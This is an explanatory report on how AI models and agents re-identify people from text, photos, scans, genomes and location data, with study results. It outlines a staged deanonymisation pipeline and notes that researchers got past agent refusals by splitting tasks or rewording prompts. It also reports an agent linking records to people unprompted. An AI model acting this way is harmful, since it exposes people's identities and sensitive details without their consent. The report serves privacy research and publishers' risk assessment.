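In November, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reported a controlled test in which five models were given one text at a time and asked for the author's name, with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. The largest set of texts was 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The conference had records of who wrote each review but had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so no model could have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude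 Opus 5.5, from September, for 49%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest model, for 5%. Even someone who had the list of reviewers and picked a name at random would be right only once in 3,342 tries.

A review's subject also narrows down who could have written it, apart from its writing style. Desai and colleagues tested this on 34 recent papers by asking Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who worked on each paper's topic. The model named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked directly who wrote it, the model named one 76% of the time. Even that last gain may come partly from technical detail and references rather than style. In a separate set of published reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't.

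The results largely support Mills on who is at risk. Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate from 0 to 3 how familiar it was with a person, given only the name. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit it gave the right username for 31% of recent comments, but this average hides an enormous range:

| Author's posts and comments in that subreddit in the past year | Comments for which Fable 5.2 named the right account |
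|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1 to 50 | 13% |
| Over 500 | 69% |

So the models recognise writers who are well represented in their training data, but nobody has shown that they can recognise just anyone from a single text. A writer can be well represented without being famous, since most of these Reddit users are known only by a username. Linking that username to a real name is a further step, which usually needs web search. Longer reasoning also helped with less familiar writers. When the researchers let Fable 5.2 reason for as long as possible, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on slightly familiar accounts, though there were only 19 of these, and from zero to 8% on unfamiliar ones.

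An attacker can also use the model's stated confidence to tell which answers to trust. On the texts from public sources, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for about a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Even if average accuracy is low, an attacker with thousands of unsigned texts can discard the low-confidence answers and keep a list of names that is mostly correct.

Author recognition is closer to new inference than most of what models do with text. A reviewer's colleagues might recognise a few reviews, but no investigator knows the writing of 3,342 people. A publisher can't rely on the model's explanation to find and delete the clue. Piper thought that Claude's reasons for naming her were often nonsense, invented after the fact. Desai and colleagues found that about 96% of the factual claims they could check in such explanations were true, but a true statement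 about an author may not be what led the model to the name.

Newer text may reveal less about its author, because chatbots have written or edited so much of it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* that AI editing reduced variation in the complexity of people's writing by 21% to 50%. In Desai and colleagues' test, models named the author of only 1% to 4% of the published reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-written. An archive from before 2022 could therefore expose its authors more than a similar collection written today.

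### What writers expect, and what they can consent to

People who agree to have their words released usually decide by rereading them. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They showed each of 240 US adults four short comments from the same invented collection that Du and colleagues used, and asked how likely a language model was to be able to infer each of eight attributes. Each comment revealed exactly one of them. In a comment about turning 30, for example, the phrase "folks respected me driving them around more" reveals that the writer is a taxi driver.

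Participants rated the right attribute as likely or very likely 48% of the time, compared with 40% for someone choosing at random among the five possible answers. Only 8% of participants caught all four attributes, compared with 2.6% expected by chance, and 14% missed all four, compared with 13% by chance. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Frequent chatbot users did no better than the rest.

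Participants also suspected many attributes that the comments didn't reveal. Wang and colleagues calculated a second score that gives half its weight to spotting the revealed attribute and half to ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58, compared with the 0.50 that a person would have scored by answering "unlikely" to everything.

The survey may overstate or understate how well people notice what their own writing reveals. Participants knew it was about privacy, so they were probably more alert than someone writing an ordinary post. But the comments weren't their own, and a real taxi driver might more easily notice that a remark about driving people around reveals the job.

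A contributor's approval of a text is weak evidence that they accept what a model can infer from it, because many would object if they knew. After Wang and colleagues revealed the answers, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four comments, while 28% weren't concerned about any. A publisher could make this approval more informed by running a strong model on each contribution and showing the contributor the inferences before asking for consent. Contributors would still need help acting on what they learned, because participants who knew which attribute to hide succeeded in only 28% of their rewrites.

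Showing people what today's models infer from their text doesn't tell them whether a later model could recognise them, because that depends on text outside the release. If someone gives an unsigned interview and then posts under their own name for five years, future models could use those posts to recognise who gave the interview. Deleting the posts won't remove what existing models have already learned from them. Neither the contributor nor the publisher can judge this risk by rereading the interview.

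## Can AI agents find the name behind a pseudonymous text?

Even when a model doesn't recognise a writer, an agent with web search may find the name by following up details in the text. It infers where the writer lives and what they do, searches for people who fit, and checks each candidate against the text.

This ability is hard to test because researchers need to know the right answer, and identifying the owner of a truly pseudonymous account would expose that person. Lermen and colleagues therefore used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had already revealed their names by linking to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model condensed each user's posts into a description and deleted anything that led straight to the user, such as a personal website or username. It kept employers, universities, hobbies and even colleagues' names, since searching for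 a colleague's name finds the colleague rather than the user.

Given only this description, the agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly, or 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for almost all the others. Its *precision*, the share of its guesses that were right, was 90%. At $1 to $4 per attempt, each correct name cost between $1.50 and $6.

The agent did less well in two small tests on Reddit. In the first, it named 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong guesses. In the second, it named 9 of 36 people who asked for career advice on a software forum, with one wrong guess. Many of the career posts discussed software jobs in general terms and mentioned no employer or project that the agent could look up.

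### Finding one account among 89,000

Lermen and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the agent's success was due to the search engine, and they couldn't adjust the agent to make fewer mistakes. They therefore built a second attack in separate stages and used it for the reverse task, in which the attacker knows someone's LinkedIn profile and wants to find their pseudonymous account, as a stalker or an employer might. The *candidate pool*, the set of accounts the attacker searches for a match, contained about 89,000 active Hacker News users.

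1. **Extract.** A language model turns each account's posts into a short biography, and does the same with the jobs and degrees on the LinkedIn profile.
2. **Search.** Software converts every biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then retrieves the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. **Reason.** A cheap model reads the 100 biographies and picks the likeliest match, or none. A more capable model then examines that one pair closely.
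4. **Calibrate.** The more capable model states how confident it is, and the attacker accepts only matches above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong matches but misses more people.

The researchers ran the attack on 987 LinkedIn profiles. For comparison, they adapted the method from the Netflix study to 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. The table shows each method's *recall* (the share of findable people it finds) when the threshold is set to reach a given precision.

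| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the older method found one person, search alone found about 43, and search with reasoning found about 445. Embeddings are good at finding similar programmers but poor at identifying the right one among them.

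The older method does badly here mainly because it can't use prose. It remains strong on the kind of data it was designed for. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested it against AI agents on samples of 1,000 Netflix subscribers. When the attacker knew eight films with slightly wrong ratings and dates, the older method found the right subscriber about 98% of the time and GPT-5 did so 99% of the time. With only two films, GPT-5 reached 79%, the older method 56% to 60%, and Claude 4.5 53%. Language models therefore add less new risk for publishers of tables than for publishers of interviews or forum posts.

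Lermen and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could link two accounts held by the same person. They split 5,000 Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later half, a year apart, and hid the later halves among 10,000 candidates. The attack matched 67% of the users at 90% precision and 38% at 99% precision. So someone who abandons an account and opens a new one a year later may still be linked to their old posts. However, two halves of one account probably resemble each other more than two accounts that a person deliberately keeps separate.

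In this test the attack calibrated its answers with a tournament, in which a model repeatedly compared two proposed matches and judged which was more plausible. The attacker then kept the highest-ranked ones. At 99% precision, the tournament raised recall from 20% to 38%. It works only for someone attacking many accounts at once, because a stalker looking for one person has no other matches to compare.

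People who write little that is distinctive are much harder to match. The researchers tried to link users' posts across different Reddit film forums using only their opinions of films, and matched 8.5% of 9,781 users at 90% precision. The rate was 3% for users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

### Precision when most targets can't be found

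In all the results so far, every target had a match to find. In practice, many people behind pseudonymous accounts have no LinkedIn profile or second account, and any match the attacker proposes for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

- π is the share of targets who have a match in the candidate pool.
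- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those targets whom the attacker matches correctly. It is the same as recall.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of those targets whom the attacker matches to the wrong candidate.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of targets *without* a match for whom the attacker proposes one anyway.

The formula divides the number of correct matches by the number of matches the attacker proposes. Suppose an attacker has a TPR of 0.5, an FMR of 0.03 and an FPIR of 0.01, and tries to identify 10,000 people.

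| Targets with a match | Correct matches | Wrong, though a match existed | Wrong, with no match to find | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 300 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 30 | 90 | 81% |
| 100 | 50 | 3 | 99 | 33% |

The attacker is equally skilled in every row. Precision falls because the people who can't be found generate false matches and no correct ones.

An attacker's precision, the share of its guesses that are right, won't carry over from tests to ordinary accounts, even if its rate of wrong guesses does, as Lermen and colleagues argue it should. Their web-search agent named the wrong person for 7% of its targets. If it also named someone for 7% of the people who can't be found, and only one target in ten could be found, its precision would fall from 90% to about 47%.

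An attacker can respond by raising the threshold. The researchers calculate that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their attack on the split Reddit histories, without the tournament, would still find about 9% of findable users at 90% precision. Their data can't support this estimate, because it requires an FPIR of about one in a million and they tested only about 5,000 targets without a match. The estimate must therefore come from a threshold at which none of the 5,000 produced a false match. The true FPIR at that threshold could still be as high as three in 5,000, which would make precision less than 2%.

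A release can be unsafe even when the attacker's precision is low. In the last row of the table, the attacker narrows 10,000 people to 152 proposed matches, a third of which are correct. A blackmailer could check all 152 by hand or write to everyone on the list. The 102 incorrect matches point to people who have nothing to do with the data but may be harmed too.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

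The Interviewer release shows how these attacks work on people whose identities the researchers didn't know beforehand. On 4 December 2025, Anthropic (2025) published interviews with 1,250 people about how they used AI at work: 125 scientists, 125 people in creative professions and 1,000 people from a wide range of other jobs. Anthropic recruited them through crowdworking platforms, and Claude interviewed each for 10 to 15 minutes. All consented to the public release of their transcripts.

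Anthropic had redacted some details, but the scientists' answers still contained clues because Claude had asked them to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output. A transcript could therefore describe a published paper closely without giving its title. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) reports sending Anthropic the first examples of identifications one day after the release.

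Li used a model to pick out the 24 transcripts in which scientists mentioned published work, then had an agent search for matching publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. The agent gave its highest confidence rating to matches for seven transcripts, and Li accepted six of them after comparing the interviews with the publications. Some of the matching publications were dissertations, which identify the interviewee because they have one author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the search to that group.

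The seventh scientist's main project was apparently still under review at a journal. The agent found earlier papers by largely the same team, and Li expects the scientist to be easier to identify once the new paper comes out.

Some participants risked more than losing their anonymity, because they had doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break an employer's or a journal's rules.

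Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and to ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the consent terms in the dataset's description, but by 8 January 2026 it had done nothing else. Participants could easily have expected more, since Claude had told those in the general group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic's advice also relied on people knowing which details identify them, and most people are bad at judging that. For interviews since 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses in line with the choices each participant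 makes during the session.

In February, Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on transcripts of 33 scientists talking about past research. It proposed 11 names and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names to be right and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted the public profiles of the scientists named. Neither they nor Li had the true names to check against, and a careful comparison can still be wrong, as with the senator in the Australian medical data.

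Two later studies covered all 1,250 transcripts. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) found verifiable evidence for 53 of them pointing to one person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) was stricter, accepting a name only if it came up in at least three of four separate searches. This produced names for 43 participants, or 3.4%. A wrong name would also pass if the agent repeated it in three searches, so the test measures consistency more than correctness.

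The first of those searches shows the problem of unfindable targets. It produced high-confidence answers for 124 transcripts, but 60 of those answers were only the published dataset itself and three were an organisation. The other 61 named a person, but the repeat searches didn't confirm several of those names.

Model refusals gave little protection. Li avoided them by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks, and Lermen and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt were enough to overcome an agent's refusal. Wen and Li also tried a version that asked only for public works matching the details in an interview, never for anyone's identity, and it found 27 of the 43 people.

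### Later models, and what they already remember

To measure accuracy, Wen and Li needed interviews for which they knew the subject's name. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions, and had a model write an interview for each based on facts from that person's web pages. The interviews left out names and other direct identifiers. Human judges couldn't distinguish the interviews from real Interviewer transcripts.

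In October 2026, Wen and Li reported results for 15 model configurations. The best five, which included versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7, named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Two of the five, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring their use. A model could suggest several names for one interview, and the researchers counted it as correct if any of them was right, which somewhat inflates the 48%. However, the models' confidence ratings were a good guide to which names were right. For the six strongest configurations that used search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those the model rated as high confidence.

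The people in this test had sought publicity, and 249 of them were journalists or filmmakers, so the results don't apply to the general population. Even among them, the models on average confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li suggest this is because a professor's university, field and publications together identify one person, while an actor shares each film credit with a large cast.

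A similar doubt applies to the Hacker News users, because people who link their accounts to LinkedIn profiles are not trying hard to hide and may have posted more specific details than people who are. Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may therefore overstate how many people an attacker would find.

The models' training data may also have included information about these people. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit but not on LinkedIn profiles. They doubt that memory fully explains the results, because giving a model more time to reason improved them. Wen and Li measured the effect of memory directly by turning off web search. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still named 15% to 28% of the people.

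In roughly half of their successes with search turned on, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash typed the right name into a query before it had appeared in any search result, so they were checking a guess they had already made. In most of the other half, the name appeared in the results first, and with search off, the models named only about a fifth of those people. An obscure person is therefore safer from these models, but only while a search doesn't turn up their name. Across all the models with search, once the right name appeared in the results, the agent chose it 91% of the time.

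Ko and colleagues tested an AI agent on the search histories AOL released in 2006. They excluded people who had searched for their own names and selected 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests. A Gemini agent with web access proposed names for ten of these people that the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. Ten in 40 isn't an estimate for the whole file, because the researchers chose promising histories. But these ten people were still identifiable about twenty years after AOL withdrew the file, and their searches may be about illnesses, debts or family crises.

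Agents can also identify people without being asked. When Ko and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 artificial records and a harmless analysis task, it linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A company using an agent for routine work could therefore accidentally expose someone in its data.

Researchers made all the identifications described here, and they withheld the names. None of these studies documents a stalker, insurer or employer using an agent to identify someone, though a secret attack might never be discovered.

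### Anonymised court decisions

The main contrary result comes from Switzerland, where the Federal Supreme Court removes people's names from its rulings before publishing them. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) asked several language models to name the people in 7,673 rulings from 2019. The court, which knows the names, checked the plausible guesses and found that the models had identified one person.

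This number is a limited guide to present risks, because the models that found this person were tiny by current standards and none of the models tested could search the web. The researchers tried GPT-4 on only the 50 rulings for which other models had made the most plausible guesses, and it declined to name anyone.

They also tested seven rulings that they had already linked to newspaper stories by hand. Without the articles, no model identified anyone. When the researchers added a search tool that retrieved the most relevant passages from nearly 2,000 articles, GPT-4 identified five of the seven people, although it gave the full name of only one. It missed the two that the researchers had found easiest. Gathering the articles had taken a lot of manual work, because each story mentioned different details and only several together identified the person. Agents with web search can now do much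 of that work, so a court that wants to know its current risk would have to repeat the test with such an agent.

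## What can AI read from images, medical scans, genomes and location records?

A publisher can reread an interview before releasing it and notice at least some of the clues in it. Few people can spot the clues in the background of a photograph, and nobody can find them in a genome by eye. Publishers have therefore relied on experts to find them, and the experts sometimes missed a great deal.

### Photographs of rooms and belongings

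Research on image privacy used to concentrate on the people in the images. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, studied Reddit photos that mostly show nobody, such as photos of kitchens and dormitory rooms. They worked out facts about the people who had posted the photos, including age, income and place of residence, and kept the 554 facts that the person's recent comments did not contradict.

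GPT-4V, the best of seven models, got 77.6% of these facts right, and 76.4% when no part of a person was visible. In one photo it recognised a football team's logo on the wall and placed the owner in Wisconsin. It did best on sex (94.5%) and worst on income (46.3%). As in the tests on Reddit comments, the researchers could score only facts they had inferred themselves, so the results can't show whether a model can infer more than people can. Labelling the photos took the researchers about 40 hours, worth $1,400, while GPT-4V took five minutes and cost $12.

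The seven models ranked in almost the same order here as on MMMU, a general test of reasoning about images. This suggests that inference improves along with general image reasoning, even when nobody is working on inference specifically. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the question. GPT-4V refused more than half the time and got 20.6% right when asked plainly, but got 76% right when the researchers presented the task as a game.

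### Locating a photograph

AI can often work out roughly where a photo was taken, even without landmarks or location data. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world that had neither. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of them within 1 km of where they were taken and 58.5% within 25 km, at a cost of about $0.17 per photo.

Most of these photos came from public collections, so the model may have seen some of them in training. The investigative group Bellingcat avoided this problem by testing models on 52 photos that had never been online (Postma and Ramalho, 2026, *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*). Several models placed at least ten within 1 km, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. These results are close enough to the earlier rates that memorization probably isn't the main explanation.

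Models are clearly better than ordinary people at working out where a photo was taken. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models and 268 people with little experience of the task on 500 photos from California, some of them selfies or pictures of private homes. Of the answers the reasoning models gave, 11.6% were within 564 metres of the true location, roughly twice the rate for the people. On the street scenes in *GeoAgent* (2026), the best model named the right city in 50.1% of cases, compared with 7.1% for the human reference group.

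The comparison with experts is closer. Georgia Tech (2026) reports that on a test of 500 images, the best model scored 90% and a team of top players of GeoGuessr, a game about locating Street View images, scored 96%. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports a median error of 37 km for its best model on 6,000 Flickr photos, against 151 km for the top division of GeoGuessr players. But the players located different images, so these two errors don't show which is better.

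Models still have difficulty inferring exact addresses from photos. In *ERGeoBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash named the right street only 5% to 9% of the time, depending on how much of the surroundings it could see. But a model's median error can understate the risk to people whose photos it locates precisely. Anthropic found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had almost the same median error as Claude Sonnet 5 (385 and 384 km) but placed 16.7% of photos within 1 km, compared with Sonnet's 9.9%.

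Shi and colleagues found that climate, vegetation and building density mostly narrow a photo to a region, and that small local details pinpoint the spot. When they altered those details, the share of photos Gemini placed within 1 km of the true location fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. The models' own explanations are a less reliable guide to which clues they used, since experts who checked them for Georgia Tech found some invented details.

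### Sexual orientation and politics from faces

In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a much-disputed study of photos from a dating site. Given photos of one gay and one straight man, their model identified the gay man 81% of the time. The figure for women was 71%. Human judges scored 61% for men and 54% for women. Pairs make the task easier than it would be in most groups, where fewer than half the people are gay. In the researchers' simulation of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, only 47 of the 100 men the model ranked as most likely to be gay were gay, even with five photos of each man.

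Wang and Kosinski thought the model was partly detecting face shape. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell objected that gay and straight people also present themselves differently. In their survey of 8,000 Americans, the groups differed in how often they wore makeup, glasses or beards, and in the angle from which they took selfies, which changes how wide a jaw or forehead looks. John Leuner repeated the study in 2019 and found that a model could still predict sexual orientation better than chance from heavily blurred photos, which show little facial detail.

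The evidence on politics is similar. Kosinski reported in 2021 that a model could tell liberals from conservatives in 72% of pairs, or 69% when both people had the same age, sex and ethnicity. Kosinski and colleagues later photographed 591 people under controlled conditions, with neutral expressions, hair pulled back and no makeup. The correlation between the model's predictions and people's politics was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, and human judges did about as well. Facial features themselves may therefore be weakly related to politics, but grooming and pose probably explain much of the earlier result.

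The cause matters a good deal to someone releasing passport photos, who can't assume that the 81% applies, but hardly at all to someone releasing dating profiles, since those photos include the grooming.

### Sex in the retina and race in X-rays

Medical images provide the clearest cases of AI finding information that no expert had seen in them. Researchers usually report these results as an AUC, the probability that a model scores a random person in the target group higher than a random person outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

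Eye doctors have examined retinas since the mid-1800s but knew of no way to tell a man's from a woman's. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a model that could, with an AUC of 0.97. The result surprised specialists, and in 2020 Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated it. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues replicated it in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), using software that requires no programming. They trained their model on 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study, and reached an AUC of 0.93.

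The model was right for 86.5% of new UK Biobank photos but only 78.6% of photos from an eye hospital. Much of the drop came from patients with damage to the fovea, the small central area of the retina responsible for sharp vision. Accuracy was 69.4% for them and 85.4% for the other patients, so the fovea probably carries part of the signal. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) also got a weaker result, an AUC of 0.80, for a varied group of patients.

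Researchers have since identified some of the differences. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, women tend to have a more oval optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one artery that runs closer to the fovea. A simple statistical model using known features like these reached an AUC of only 0.78 in young adults, so much of what the larger models detect is still unexplained.

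AI can also predict a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists had assumed they couldn't do themselves. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models on three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 200,000 images, to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even when the researchers trained a model on one collection and tested it on another. Models trained on chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck could also predict race, though less accurately from mammograms (AUC 0.81).

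The researchers then tried to find the signal by testing possible explanations one at a time.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Different illnesses | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | up to 0.61 |
| Several factors together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | up to 0.65 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.96 for Black patients |
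| Illness visible in the image | Use only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.91 to 0.95 |

None of these came close to explaining the result. One ninth of an image was usually enough, and no single region was essential. The models also worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

When Gichoya and colleagues trained a model to predict race using patients chosen so that diseases were equally common in each group, its AUC was only 0.75. An earlier study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 X-rays from another hospital. William Lotter showed in 2024 that contrast, field of view and other technical settings influence the predictions, so part of the signal may come from how staff take and process X-rays, though anyone who publishes the images releases those traces too.

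An attacker needs labelled examples to train a model to find a hidden signal like this. Here they were easy to get, because some hospitals record race alongside the images. The trained model can then be run on any other hospital's X-rays, even if the publisher has deleted the race column.

### Recognising a patient from a scan

Scans can also identify people. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification* (2022), Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues trained a model to judge whether two chest X-rays show the same person, using a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. The AUC rose from 0.86 with 100,000 training pairs to 0.99 with 800,000. One version of the model still recognised 86% of pairs taken twelve years apart. It seemed to rely mainly on the shape of the lungs and ribs, and new illnesses hardly affected it.

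An attacker needs one X-ray with a name on it, which an insurer or a former employer might have. A match then connects the name to every diagnosis listed for that patient in the public collection. False matches are a problem if the patient isn't in the collection. The best version of the model wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs from different people, so comparing one X-ray with the whole collection would produce about 2,000 false matches. An attacker who knows the patient is in the collection can take the most similar image, which belonged to the right person 99.6% of the time in the researchers' test.

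Identifying patients from their scans can also be useful. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* (Ueda, Ogawa and Ishida, 2024) presents a way to do this with CT scans so that hospitals can catch scans filed under the wrong patient.

People can be identified from head scans using ordinary photos, because the scans usually include the skin. In 2019 Christopher Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reconstructed the faces of 84 volunteers from MRI scans and used commercial face-recognition software to compare them with photos of the volunteers. The software matched 70 of the 84 (83%) correctly at the first attempt. A search among millions of photos would be much harder, but an attacker who knows which clinic ran a study may have only a few hundred candidates.

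### Genomes

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, let researchers publish his genome in 2007 but asked them to withhold one gene, APOE. The ε4 version of this gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. One of his grandmothers had the disease, and Watson didn't want to know his own risk.

Deleting the gene from Watson's public genome didn't stop others from inferring which version he carried. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so each version of a gene usually comes with particular variants nearby. Researchers knew from other people's DNA which nearby variants usually accompany ε4. If 25% of people carry ε4, and a nearby variant occurs in 90% of carriers and 5% of everyone else, a person with that variant has a 0.225/(0.225 + 0.0375) = 86% chance of carrying ε4. Dale Nyholt, Chang-En Yu and Peter Visscher pointed this out without publishing Watson's result. Two million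 letters of DNA around the gene were then removed from the public version, but anyone who had already downloaded the genome still had them.

A genome can also lead to its donor's name. In many countries, sons get both their Y chromosome and their surname from their father. Melissa Gymrek and colleagues used this in 2013 to identify men who had given DNA anonymously for research:

1. They read a set of repeated sequences on the man's Y chromosome.
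2. They searched for the same pattern in public genealogy databases, where hobbyists post their results under their surnames.
3. They combined the likely surname with the man's age and state, which are often published with research samples, and searched public records.

They estimated that the second step would give the right surname for about 12% of white American men. Each correct surname could expose a whole family, and the team identified nearly 50 people from a handful of them.

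Since then, genealogy databases have grown so much that the surname is often unnecessary. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues calculated in 2018 that about 60% of Americans of European descent had a third cousin or closer relative in a database of 1.28 million people. An investigator can build family trees from such matches and look for someone of the right age in the right place, as police did that year to find the Golden State Killer. Once a database covers about 2% of a population, nearly everyone in that population has a match, so people can become identifiable because a third cousin they have never met joined the database.

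A published genome can also expose the health of the donor's relatives. If it contains two copies of ε4, every child of the donor must have at least one. The donor cannot consent on behalf of these children, some of whom may not have been born yet. In 2013 researchers published the genome of HeLa cells, which doctors had taken from Henrietta Lacks in 1951 without asking. Lacks had been dead for more than sixty years, but her family objected and the researchers took the data offline. The secrecy lifetime of a genome can therefore be longer than the donor's life. Geneticists will keep learning what more of its variants do, although there is a limit to how well DNA can predict traits.

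### Location records

Phone companies have shared customers' location records with the names removed, on the theory that one person is hard to find among millions. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) recounts an earlier finding that four points were enough to single out 95% of the people in a dataset of 1.5 million. A point is a place and time, such as near a certain phone mast between 8 and 9 on a Tuesday morning. An attacker could get four points from someone's social media posts.

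Critics replied that uniqueness would disappear in larger datasets. Khaled El Emam, who also led the review of attacks on health data, estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique in a file of roughly 20 million. To check this, Farzanehfar and colleagues measured uniqueness in samples of different sizes, using three months of records from a million people. Two known points were enough to single out 86% of people in a sample of 200,000, but only 69% in the full million. Four points still singled out 98% of the million.

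They then used two methods to estimate uniqueness in larger populations. First, they simulated people's movements using data on how often and when people make calls and how they divide their time between places. The simulation estimated that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. It isn't exact. Adding people can only reduce uniqueness, yet the simulation estimated 99% for 20 million people, more than the 98% measured for one million. When the researchers varied its assumptions, the estimate for 20 million ranged from 43% to 100%.

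Their second method gives a minimum. They proved that each additional person reduces uniqueness by less than the one before, provided that people's movements are independent and follow the same overall pattern. A straight line continuing the decline at the edge of the data must therefore lie below the true curve:

uniqueness(*N*) ≥ uniqueness(1 million) − (*N* − 1 million) × current decline per person

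With four points, uniqueness was falling by about 1.3 percentage points per additional million people. At that rate, it would be at least 73% for 20 million people and at least 22% for 60 million. With five points, it would be at least 87% for 60 million.

El Emam's method assumes that everyone who isn't unique has exactly one match, which produces the lowest possible estimate. Applied to the sample of 200,000, it predicts that 30% of the million would be unique with two points, less than half the true figure. The evidence is therefore strongly against the 1% estimate, though the exact figure for a whole country remains uncertain.

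How well a crowd hides someone also depends on which facts the attacker knows. Sekara, Mones and Jonsson (2018), in *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior*, studied which apps 3.5 million people used on their phones. Four apps chosen at random from each user's apps were enough to single out 21.8% of users, while each user's four rarest apps were enough to single out 91.2%.

### Which of these inferences are new?

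Most of these findings are cheaper versions of what skilled people could already do, and several needed no AI at all.

| Finding | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Personal facts from photos of rooms | Cheaper | The researchers had worked out the answers by eye |
| Where someone took a photo | Mostly cheaper | A few experts do about as well |
| Two X-rays of the same patient | Cheaper | Forensic experts identify bodies this way, but can't search 100,000 images |
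| Faces from head scans | Cheaper | An acquaintance might recognise the reconstructed face |
| Watson's APOE, surnames and cousins | Cheaper | Geneticists could do it by hand once others had shared enough DNA |
| One person from four places and times | Cheaper | It takes only a simple search |
| Sexual orientation or politics from faces | Unsettled | The models may be using grooming and pose, which people can also see |
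| Sex from retinal photographs | New | Specialists knew of no way to do it |
| Race from X-rays | New | Radiologists can't do it, and nobody has fully explained the signal |

Two of the X-ray collections that Gichoya and colleagues used, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, had been available to researchers since 2019, three years before the study came out. If the collections' publishers had asked a panel of radiologists before release whether the images revealed race, the panel would almost certainly have said no. A more useful question would have been whether anyone had a large set of similar images with race recorded, because such a set was enough to find out.

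## Can the improvement of inference be forecast?

A publisher can try to forecast future attacks in four ways: follow the trend across models, attack the data now with unusual effort, extrapolate to larger populations, or check how older data has held up against current models. Each method captures part of the change, but none reliably predicts when an attack will become possible.

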